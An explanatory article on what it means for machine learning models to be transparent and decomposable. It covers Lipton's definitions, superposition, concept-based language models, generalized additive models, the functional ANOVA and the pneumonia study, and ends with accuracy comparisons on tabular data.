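# Transparent and Decomposable Models: What the Claim Means and How to Test It

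## What "transparent" and "decomposable" mean

A machine learning model is transparent if a person can understand the model as a whole, its individual parts, or the procedure that trained it. In a decomposable model, every input, parameter and calculation has an explanation a person can understand. The opposite of a transparent model is usually called a black box, which may predict well even though nobody can follow how. Transparency matters in practice because lenders, hospitals and courts all use machine predictions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has trained its credit models with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, citing interpretability as one reason.

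Neural networks, which are now used for most of the demanding tasks in the field, are opaque by default. Some researchers train models whose parts are readable from the start, while others look for readable parts inside a finished network. Both groups claim much the same thing, that a person can go through the model one dimension at a time and the model keeps what it learned. Whether this is true depends on what "dimension", "go through" and "keeps" mean, and researchers use these words quite differently.

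### The model and its dimensions

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that takes an input *x* and gives a prediction, with parameters *θ* already set by earlier data. Newton's law of gravitation is a model in this sense, with the gravitational constant as its parameter. So is a neural network with billions of parameters, and Gambhir and colleagues hold that size is the only real difference between the two. A learned model is one whose parameters come from training on data rather than from a person setting them by hand. The simplest example is the linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

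A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, which is the network's representation of its input at that layer. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a final representation *h* and has a list of weights *W*<sub>y</sub> for each possible next token *y*. The model multiplies *h* and *W*<sub>y</sub> entry by entry and adds up the products to get the logit of *y*, which is the token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities.

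When people speak of reading such a model dimension by dimension, "dimension" can mean any of three things. It can be an input variable, such as a patient's age. It can be a hidden unit, which is a single number in a representation. Or it can be a direction in the representation, which is a weighted combination of many units that a researcher singles out because it seems to track one property of the input. Researchers usually call a unit or direction a "feature" when they propose it as one meaningful part.

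Hidden units are often not the natural parts of a network, even though its code lists them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument for this. If we apply a random invertible linear transformation *M* to all of a network's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) and apply the inverse of *M* to the weights that come next, the two changes cancel. The network computes exactly what it did before, yet every individual coordinate now means something different, so no coordinate in such a layer had any special standing to begin with. Units in other layers do have a special standing because an activation function acts on each one separately, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. There is then some reason for features to line up with units. The paper calls this a privileged basis and stresses that it makes this alignment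 possible but doesn't ensure it.

Superposition prevents a network from being decomposed unit by unit. It occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, because one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, but rare features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. If it does, a person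 who reads a large network unit by unit is reading mixtures of features.

### Three levels of transparency

Lipton's paper is the usual starting point for definitions. He complained that authors kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word, as if the claim were an axiom. He separated three kinds of transparency, and a model can easily have one without the others.

A model is simulatable if a person can consider the whole model at once and, given the input and the parameters, work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with a handful of non-zero weights qualifies. Lipton notes that a large model may still need little work per prediction. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, may have far more nodes than any one prediction passes through. A tree twenty questions deep can have about a million end points, though each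 case takes only twenty answers. "Reasonable time" is subjective, but human attention is limited enough that people can't disagree about it by more than a few orders of magnitude.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent how strongly an input is associated with the outcome. Because the inputs must also be explainable, a model that uses anonymous or heavily engineered variables is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic.

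Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, we can describe the shape of the error surface and prove that training will reach a single solution, even on unseen data. Nobody could prove this for deep networks when Lipton wrote. He adds that humans have none of the three properties.

Once the levels of transparency are separated, linear models and trees are not always more transparent than neural networks. Lipton holds that none of these model families is interpretable as such. No one could simulate a linear model with ten thousand inputs, and an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also describes a trade-off between accuracy and decomposability. Deep networks usually run on raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something to a reader, whereas a linear model often needs elaborate hand-made inputs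 to perform comparably. In earlier work on medical records, he and two colleagues found that linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only by using such inputs and giving up decomposability. Even then, a linear model remains algorithmically transparent.

Lipton concludes from this that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should first give a specific definition. Ten years later, that advice is still needed, because papers use the same terms differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's three terms but applies "algorithmic transparency" to the path from input to output, where Lipton meant the path from data to trained model. The meaning of "decomposability" has changed more. The same paper takes it to mean that a model's components can be analysed independently. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language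 Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses "representational decomposability" for representations that separate into subspaces, so that one factor can be changed without disturbing the others. For Elhage and colleagues, a representation is decomposable if it consists of features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. They consider this the most important property because it lets someone reason about a network without holding all of it in their head.

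Lipton's definition of decomposability is much stricter than the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network with perfectly independent features at some layer could meet the *Toy Models* definition but not Lipton's, because it might combine those features through millions of weights that no one can put into words.

### A weight that changes sign

Even a decomposable model can be misleading. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu, with vaccination among its inputs. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

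For example, suppose 1,000 people are frail and 1,000 are robust. Among the frail, 800 are vaccinated, and 20 percent of those catch flu, compared with 30 percent of the unvaccinated. Among the robust, only 200 are vaccinated, and 2 percent of those catch flu, compared with 4 percent of the unvaccinated. Vaccinated people do better in both groups. But overall, 164 of the 1,000 vaccinated people caught flu, compared with 92 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, so a linear model with vaccination as its only input has a weight of +7.2 percentage points on vaccination. Adding frailty as an input and refitting the model changes that weight to −6 percentage points.

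Both models are fully visible, and anyone can work through them with a pencil. The first model does add 7.2 points to its prediction for a vaccinated person, but reading that +7.2 as a fact about vaccines is a mistake. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" only for the structure of a model and "explainability" for how that structure maps onto knowledge of the subject. They point out that Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. The flu model is likewise equally readable whether the vaccination coefficient is positive or negative, but a doctor needs to know about frailty for the reading to be useful.

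Vaccination goes with a 10-point drop in risk in the frail group and a 2-point drop in the robust group. The second model's −6 is an average that fits neither group. To fit both, a model needs an extra term for vaccination and frailty together. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning an effect of two or more dimensions together that is not the sum of their separate effects. Once a model contains interactions, nobody can fully describe what one input does without mentioning another, so reading one dimension at a time begins to fail.

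### Reading a model and explaining it

Lipton contrasts transparency, which concerns how a model works, with post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. It might be a sentence, a picture that highlights part of an image, or a list of similar cases. Its appeal is that it can explain an opaque model without reducing the model's accuracy. People are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since we may make decisions and explain them through separate processes.

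Such an account can be plausible but wrong. Lipton mentions a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model learned to produce explanations like those human players had given. Nothing in the second model's training tied those explanations to how the first model chose its actions. In the later edition of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, he wrote that researchers studying verbal explanations had avoided the question of what makes one correct, sometimes by asking people which they preferred.

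An explanation is "faithful" if it correctly predicts what the model does when someone changes the thing it explains. Even a transparent model can be explained unfaithfully. Lipton says his division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute, since some post-hoc techniques try to work out what a model's parameters do.

Gao and colleagues offer a test for separating intrinsic methods from post-hoc ones. They call a method intrinsic if its readable components lie on the path of computation that produces the output, so that modifying them directly alters the result. A concept bottleneck, which is a layer of named concepts (such as an object's colour or shape) through which a model's predictions have to go, passes the test. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large set. It counts as post-hoc because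 it approximates the original numbers and leaves an error. The test is useful but can't be sufficient, because a component can affect the output without being readable. Every unit of an ordinary opaque network lies on the path of computation, and altering it alters the output.

### A stricter definition

The company Guide Labs has put forward a definition with more conditions, alongside Steerling-8B, a language model that it trained to meet them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, begin from a two-part notion of a concept. One part is a variable in the model, something the model computes with and a person can alter. The other is a description for human readers, made up of a label, a sentence and some characteristic words. The logit of a token *y* then splits into a contribution *φ*<sub>c</sub> from each concept *c* and a remainder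 *ρ*:

logit(*y*) = *φ*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) + *φ*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) + … + *φ*<sub>n</sub>(*y*) + *ρ*(*y*)

The residual is whatever is left of the computation after subtracting the named parts. A model is inherently interpretable if its training procedure reliably produces models that meet five conditions.

- *Nativeness.* The variables that the explanation refers to take part in computing the output.
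- *Agreement.* The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention in advance. If someone switches off a concept, then |observed change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance, where both changes are changes in the logit.
- *Validity.* The interventions put the model in states for which its training prepared it. Blanking out a word is a fair test only if the model met blanks during training.
- *Interpretation.* The human description of each variable is accurate.
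- *Coverage.* The named parts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the residual is there for everyone to see.

Madsen and colleagues group the first three as causal faithfulness and the last two as semantic faithfulness, and they use an example to show why both are needed. Suppose a variable labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. Switching the variable off can change the logit by exactly the predicted amount, but the label is still incomplete, and a person who relies on it will misunderstand what the model is doing. Researchers call this "concept leakage."

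If a model's last representation is a sum of one vector per concept plus a leftover vector, and the logit is a linear function of that representation, then the logit is also a sum of one term per concept plus a leftover term. Deleting a concept at that layer removes only its term, so the predicted and measured effects on the logit match exactly. This guarantee doesn't extend to probabilities, because a token's probability depends on all the logits together, so a concept doesn't have a fixed effect on it.

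The agreement condition is harder to apply to input words. It requires a prediction made without running the altered model, but Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in the logit when a blank replaces it, which is measured by running the model with the blank in place. That leaves nothing to predict for single words. A real test would be to blank out two words at once and check whether the change in the logit equals the sum of their separate scores. It may not, because the words can interact.

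The definition also includes a tolerance and a coverage threshold but sets neither, so "inherently interpretable" means little until someone supplies the values. Coverage needs extra care because contributions can be positive or negative. If the concepts add 5 to a logit and the residual subtracts 4, the logit is 1. The concepts' coverage is then 500 percent if measured against the logit, or five ninths if measured against the sum of the absolute contributions.

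Both editions of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* limit the guarantee to specified questions about the output and state that it is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". In Steerling-8B, the concept layer sits between the main body of the network and the final step that scores tokens. A reader can learn how much "legal text" contributed to a word, but how the earlier layers decided that the passage was legal text remains as obscure as in any other network. Steerling-8B therefore has one decomposable layer but is not a decomposable model by Lipton's standard, which requires an explanation of every parameter and calculation.

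Other definitions depend on the user. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines a function as interpretable to a person if that person's inferences always match the model's outputs, after a translation between the model's variables and their own. It also warns that a match on sample cases does not guarantee a match on new ones. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) keeps the matching requirement and adds that the model should discard information the task does not need, give its variables the same meaning people give them, and have a form its user can reason about.

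*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) starts from three premises. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. The concepts must fully determine the output. And the model may combine concepts only in ways the user can handle, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions even if each condition is clear. The second premise is stricter than Guide Labs' coverage condition, because any residual that affects the output violates it. None of the five conditions corresponds to the third premise, and this omission matters in practice because the library behind Steerling-8B contains over 33,000 concepts. A sum of that many terms may be decomposable, but nobody could simulate it. Finding out whether a person can make do with the few largest terms would require testing with people.

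### Six things to check

Under these definitions, the claim that a model can be read dimension by dimension has six parts, each of which could be false while others are true.

The parts should sum exactly to the model's output. An additive model does this by design, because its prediction is a constant plus one function of each input, *F*(*x*) = *f*<sub>0</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + …. When someone decomposes a network after training, the sum is usually approximate. Counting the difference as a residual always makes the sum exact, so exactness proves little unless the other parts cover most of the output. For example, a list of concepts that explains 3 percent of a logit sums exactly if a residual accounts for the other 97 percent.

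Next, a person must be able to interpret each part on its own. Interactions can prevent this, as in the flu example. Whether a model meets this requirement also depends heavily on what "dimension" means. A language model with an additive concept layer can meet it if the dimensions are the concepts at that layer, but fail if they are the input words, because the layers below can combine words in arbitrary ways.

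Each label should be accurate, and a person should be able to use it. The "sports" label is inaccurate because its variable also encodes gender. An accurate label is still useless if it is too vague to let anyone predict what the model will do, or if there are too many labels to take in.

The parts should be identifiable, meaning that the data and the model determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as order or scale. The transformation *M* shows that the same network can be described in infinitely many sets of coordinates, so preferring one set requires a reason beyond liking how it looks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises a related concern about methods that train a wider network to replace part of the original. The replacement can perform computations the original could not, so its parts may belong to a different function. The paper instead splits the original's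 own parameters into components, which amounts to choosing another set of coordinates for the same model. This keeps the analysis on the original model, but doesn't by itself show that these coordinates are better than others.

Madsen and colleagues deal with arbitrariness differently, by choosing the concepts before training. The decomposition is stable across runs because every run is given the same list, but a team that chose another list would get a different decomposition of an equally good model.

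Last, the model should keep its performance. Neither Lipton's three levels nor the five conditions require this, and without it the other requirements are easy to meet. A model that predicts the same flu risk for everybody is exact, complete, easy to read and honestly labelled, but useless to a doctor. Barbiero and colleagues maintain that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Only a comparison with an opaque model of similar size, data and computing effort can settle this.

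The different parts of the claim need different kinds of evidence. We can't use a proof about the form of a function to show that its labels are true, or a reader's confidence in a label to show that the parts sum to the model. A common intervention in the table below is ablation, which means removing or resetting one part of a model and measuring the change in its output.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that tests it |
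|---|---|
| The parts sum exactly to the model | Mathematical proof from the model's form; for a finished network, the error left after rebuilding its representation from the parts |
| The parts cover most of the output | Size of the residual; loss of performance when only the named parts remain |
| A person can read each part alone | Proof that the model has no interactions; interventions on two parts at once |
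| Each label is true and usable | Ablation and other interventions on the labelled part; studies in which people predict the model's behaviour |
| The parts are not arbitrary | Proof of identifiability; comparison of parts across repeated training runs |
| Performance is kept | Comparison with an opaque model given the same data and computing effort |

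## Mathematical proof: models that are a sum of one function per input

A mathematical proof shows that a person can read a model one input at a time if the model computes a separate function of each input and adds up the results. The proof takes one line, but its conditions are demanding. Many accurate models only nearly fit this form, and there is often more than one way to write the same function as a sum.

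### The additive model

A generalized additive model has the form

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>n</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub>)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, *b* is a constant, and each *f*<sub>i</sub> is a function of a single input, which a person can draw as a curve. The link function *g* sets the scale on which the parts add up. A model of house prices can use dollars. A model of a probability *p* usually uses the log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because the sum can fall below 0 or above 1. Linear and logistic regression are the special cases in which every curve is a straight line.

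Suppose a patient's first input changes from *a* to *a*′ and the rest stay the same. Subtracting the old score from the new one cancels every other term, leaving *f*<sub>1</sub>(*a*′) − *f*<sub>1</sub>(*a*). This difference doesn't depend on the patient's other inputs, so if the first input is age, one curve shows how age affects the model's score for every possible patient.

The same subtraction gives a test for additivity. If a model is additive in two inputs, then *F*(*a*′, *c*′) − *F*(*a*′, *c*) − *F*(*a*, *c*′) + *F*(*a*, *c*) is always zero. For the four risks in the earlier flu example, it is 20 − 30 − 2 + 4 = −8 percentage points, so no sum of a vaccination curve and a frailty curve can fit all four.

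The result depends on *g*. In percentage points, vaccination is associated with a larger drop in risk among the frail (10) than among the robust (2). In log odds, the drop is smaller among the frail (0.54) than among the robust (0.71). A model that is additive in log odds is not additive in probabilities. Adding 1 to log odds of −2 raises the probability from 12 to 27 percent, while adding 1 to log odds of 4 raises it only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent.

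To let some inputs act together, statisticians add terms for pairs:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b* + Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>)

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) calls a model that also includes functions of pairs of inputs a GA<sup>2</sup>M, and still counts it as intelligible because each pair can be viewed as a heat map. But the one-line proof no longer applies. If the model pairs age with cancer, the effect of age depends on whether the patient has cancer, so a reader needs the heat map as well as the curve for age.

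The proof also doesn't show that the inputs are meaningful. An additive model of an image might have one curve per pixel, but nobody would learn much from the effect of the pixel in row 40, column 12. Every model is additive if we can choose the inputs freely. If we define *z* as the output of any neural network and treat *z* as the input, the network is a sum with the single term *z*. Lipton's requirement that the inputs themselves have an explanation rules this out.

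### How an Explainable Boosting Machine fits the curves

The best-known modern additive model is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), part of Microsoft's open-source library InterpretML. Its documentation page, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, describes a model of the form above whose curves come from gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small corrections. The procedure is roughly as follows.

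1. The program divides each input's range into bins and starts with the same prediction for every case.
2. It computes the error that remains for each case and fits a shallow decision tree to those errors, using the first input only.
3. It multiplies the tree's output by a small number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the first input's curve.
4. It recomputes the errors and repeats the last two steps for the second input, the third and so on. After the last input it returns to the first, for thousands of rounds.
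5. It adds up all the trees that belong to one input. A tree that uses only age is a step function of age, and so is a sum of such trees, which means that thousands of trees collapse into one curve.
6. It looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error and fits a two-way table for each of the strongest pairs.

By default, InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* uses up to 1,024 bins per input and a learning rate of 0.04. It repeats the training 16 times on different parts of the data and averages the resulting curves. The model stays additive because an average of sums is also a sum.

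The small learning rate matters when inputs overlap. Suppose two inputs are identical and every tree fits the remaining error perfectly. With a learning rate of 1, the first input would be assigned the whole effect and the second would get a flat curve. With a rate of 0.04, the first is assigned 51 percent of the effect and the second 49 percent. According to WV View's *Interpretable Machine Learning with Explainable Boosting Machine*, a teaching page, the algorithm's developers argue that small steps reduce the influence of input order. An even split is a sensible convention, but any other split would fit the data equally well.

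Since February 2024, the default has been to smooth the curves and give some priority to the inputs that help most, instead of using a pure round-robin. InterpretML warns that this may change the curves' shape. The same data can therefore give different curves in different versions of the software, but each set describes its own model exactly.

### AND, exclusive-or and the functional ANOVA

To say how much of a function one-input curves can capture, we need a rule for dividing it up. The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) writes any function as

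*F*(*x*) = *f*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>) + …

and continues up to a term that involves all the inputs. If the inputs are independent, *f*<sub>0</sub> is the average of *F*. Each *f*<sub>i</sub> is the average of *F* at a given value of *x*<sub>i</sub>, minus *f*<sub>0</sub>. Each *f*<sub>ij</sub> is the average at given values of both inputs, minus everything already counted. Every term then averages to zero over each of its inputs, and the variances of the terms add up to the variance of *F*. With 46 inputs there are 2<sup>46</sup> terms, about 70 trillion, so practical models usually stop at pairs.

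The function *x*<sub>1</sub> AND *x*<sub>2</sub> outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips (0 or 1), the average output is 1/4. The average is 1/2 when *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and 0 when *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0. Subtracting the overall average of 1/4 gives the curve for *x*<sub>1</sub>, which is +1/4 at 1 and −1/4 at 0. The curve for *x*<sub>2</sub> is the same. The interaction is what remains of the output after subtracting the overall average and both curves.

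| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | *f*<sub>0</sub> | *f*<sub>1</sub> | *f*<sub>2</sub> | *f*<sub>12</sub> | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |

Each of the three varying terms is always either 1/4 or −1/4, so each has a variance of 1/16. These variances add up to 3/16, which is the variance of an output that equals 1 a quarter of the time (1/4 × 3/4). The two curves account for two thirds of the variance, so someone who reads only the curves misses the other third.

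With exclusive-or, the output is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 once we know only one of the inputs. Both curves are therefore flat, and the interaction accounts for the entire variance of 1/4. Anyone who read this model one input at a time would conclude that neither input matters, although together they determine the output.

Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, built a continuous version of this problem. They generated data from *y* = *x*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>*x*<sub>2</sub>(1 + *x*<sub>3</sub>) plus noise, with *x*<sub>3</sub> averaging −1, so that (1 + *x*<sub>3</sub>) averages zero. They fitted several kinds of model and plotted the average prediction against *x*<sub>1</sub>. The line was nearly flat for every model, even though *x*<sub>1</sub> has a strong effect in combination with the other inputs. Shapley values,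 which divide a single prediction among the inputs, split each interaction equally among the inputs involved, and an input's share can cancel its own effect.

### Correlated inputs

Now suppose the two coin flips always agree. AND gives 1 when both are 1 and 0 when both are 0, so on this data it equals *x*<sub>1</sub> and the interaction is gone. The rule for combining the inputs is the same, but its parts have changed. They are also no longer unique, because the output also equals *x*<sub>2</sub>, and any weighted average of the two inputs gives the same predictions.

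For the cases in between, let the two flips have correlation *r*, with each still fair. The curves for AND keep their shape, each with a variance of 1/16, while the variance of the interaction becomes (1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>)/16. If the flips agree 90 percent of the time, *r* is 0.8 and the interaction accounts for only 9 percent of the total variance, down from a third. The variances of the parts also no longer add up to the total, because about 40 percent of it comes from the two curves rising and falling together, and this portion belongs to neither input alone.

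So a statement like "this interaction is weak" describes a function together with a population. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) also conclude in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that effects have no meaning apart from a data distribution.

In an additive model without pair terms, the proof holds even when the inputs are correlated. The age curve still shows exactly how the score changes when age alone changes. But if age never changes alone in the population, the curve describes cases that don't exist, and fitting the model to a slightly different sample might shift part of the effect to another input.

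### Purifying the interactions

A model with pair terms has a further problem even when its inputs are independent. Its fitting procedure can put the same effect in a curve or in a table, and the predictions will be the same. For AND, all of the following are correct:

*x*<sub>1</sub> AND *x*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − (*x*<sub>1</sub> OR *x*<sub>2</sub>) = ½*x*<sub>1</sub> + ½*x*<sub>2</sub> − ½(*x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub>)

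The left side is a table with no separate effect of either input. The middle version gives each input a full-strength effect and subtracts a table for OR. Lengerich and colleagues describe these versions as contradictory interpretations of one function. Multiplication has the same ambiguity, since *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> equals (*x*<sub>1</sub> + 1)(*x*<sub>2</sub> + 1) − 1. The first form has two separate effects and an interaction, while the second has only an interaction.

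Their remedy, called purification, moves everything it can from the tables into the curves. It subtracts the average of each row of a table from that row and adds it to the curve of the row's input. It does the same with the columns, and repeats until every row and column averages to zero. Then it moves the average of each curve into the constant.

This takes one pass on the plain AND table. The row for *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 contains 0 and 1, so we move its average of 1/2 to the curve for *x*<sub>1</sub>, leaving −1/2 and +1/2. The columns now average −1/4 and +1/4, and we move these values to the curve for *x*<sub>2</sub>. The table is left with ±1/4, the interaction we found above. The predictions stay the same throughout. Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass is enough when all combinations of inputs have equal weight, and they found in simulations that the first pass makes most of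 the correction for other weights too.

Purification visibly changed models trained on real data. In one model of California house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The error came from the separate influences of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and it disappeared once purification moved those influences into the curves for latitude and longitude. That model was built from ordinary boosted trees, which are not trained to favor single-input curves over interactions. EBM-style training fits the curves first, so there is less to move, but purification still considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function) in a model of intensive-care deaths trained this way.

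The method assumes that we know how common each combination of inputs is, because it uses those frequencies as weights in its averages. Lengerich and colleagues tried uniform weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two. In a model that imitated COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail decisions, the strength of several effects depended heavily on this choice. The result is unique only if the distribution is non-degenerate, which excludes inputs that always agree. The procedure also relies on the convention that an effect belongs to the smallest set of inputs able to express it. This convention is reasonable and makes two models comparable, but data can't confirm it.

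### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate rule-based system learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Hospitals that relied on a model with this pattern to decide admissions could have sent home the patients who most needed care.

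The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks. They chose logistic regression instead because they could not find out what other patterns like this the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets twenty years later. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, with 46 inputs each. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also built a model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 inputs and almost 200,000 patients for training. The scores below are AUC values, where AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not.

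| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive models did at least as well as the opaque ones on pneumonia and about as well as the better opaque one on readmission. The pair terms added less than 0.004 in both cases, so a model without them, whose curves a person can read one at a time, would have scored almost as well. However, all the pneumonia scores lie within 0.015 of each other, and the comparison includes no new neural network. The old one had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia dataset, which puts it roughly level with the best additive model. Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because it used categories drawn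 up by medical experts, such as age brackets. The additive model with pairs lost about 0.01 when it used the same categories.

The model again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, but this time the effect was visible in the asthma curve. A simple repair is to delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because the model is additive, this changes the scores of patients with asthma by a known amount and leaves other patients' scores unchanged, provided that asthma appears in no pair term. Retraining without the asthma input is riskier, because the model could then attribute part of the lower risk to wheezing or chronic lung disease.

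The curves also revealed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later conference talk, the researchers believe that the neural network of the 1990s had learned such patterns too. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them.

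A better test score would not have exposed these problems. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the model scores better on the test set by predicting lower risk for asthma patients, because they did die less often. He considers the unrepaired model good for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under normal care, but unfit for treatment decisions. The correct model depends on the use, and a person has to see the curve to choose it.

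Interpreting the curves still took outside knowledge. The heart rate curve showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The dataset coded both normal and unmeasured values as 0, which covered 91 percent of patients. Risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that the second could be an artefact. They assume that opaque models contain similar jumps that nobody sees. The age curve alone would mislead readers about cancer patients. Risk rose with age for people without cancer but was highest among the youngest people with cancer, so readers also need the heat map that shows age and cancer together.

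The readmission model has 4,456 terms, far too many for anyone to take in, so Caruana and colleagues list only the terms that contribute most for a given patient. For one high-risk patient, the top four were the number of inpatient stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last 6 and in the last 3. These added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log odds. The counts overlap, since a new admission raises all four. The total contribution of about 1.1, which triples the odds, is informative, but the split among the four terms reflects how the fitting procedure divided the contribution of a single fact about the patient.

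### Accuracy on tabular data

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is the most extensive recent comparison. It covers nine interpretable methods for predicting numbers and seven for predicting one of two classes, on 216 real datasets. EBMs had the best average rank at predicting numbers, but their lead over symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) was not statistically significant when the scores themselves were compared. EBMs stayed near the top when the test data had a different distribution from the training data. At predicting classes, the methods had almost indistinguishable results, with EBMs slightly ahead.

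This is good evidence that an EBM is a strong first choice among readable models. It can't show how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model, because the benchmark contains no opaque models. Its EBMs could also use pair terms. An earlier study had ranked EBMs lower, and the benchmark paper attributes the difference to that study setting the number of interactions to zero. If that is right, part of the EBM's lead comes from pair terms, which prevent a reader from considering each input separately.

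Liu and Hiabu do include opaque models. They compared EBMs with random forests and two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost and LightGBM, and with a new method of their own, Tensor Separation Learning (TSL). TSL keeps the one-input functions but multiplies them before adding:

*F*(*x*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *s*<sub>k</sub> · *h*<sub>k1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) · *h*<sub>k2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) · … · *h*<sub>kn</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub>)

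In this form, AND is the single product *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and exclusive-or is the sum of two products, *x*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>2</sub>) + (1 − *x*<sub>1</sub>)*x*<sub>2</sub>. TSL also requires every *h* to be positive and fits the products in pairs, one added and one subtracted, so that a larger factor always makes its own product larger.

The table gives results for five of the ten datasets that Liu and Hiabu report on in their main text. The numbers are typical errors (root-mean-square) on held-out data, so lower is better.

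| Dataset | EBM | TSL | Best of three opaque models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction verification | 1,738 | 624 | 369 |
| Social mobility | 20.2 | 9.5 | 17.7 |
| California housing | 48,866 | 49,376 | 44,971 |
| Red wine quality | 0.599 | 0.644 | 0.541 |
| Fish toxicity | 0.947 | 1.114 | 0.980 |

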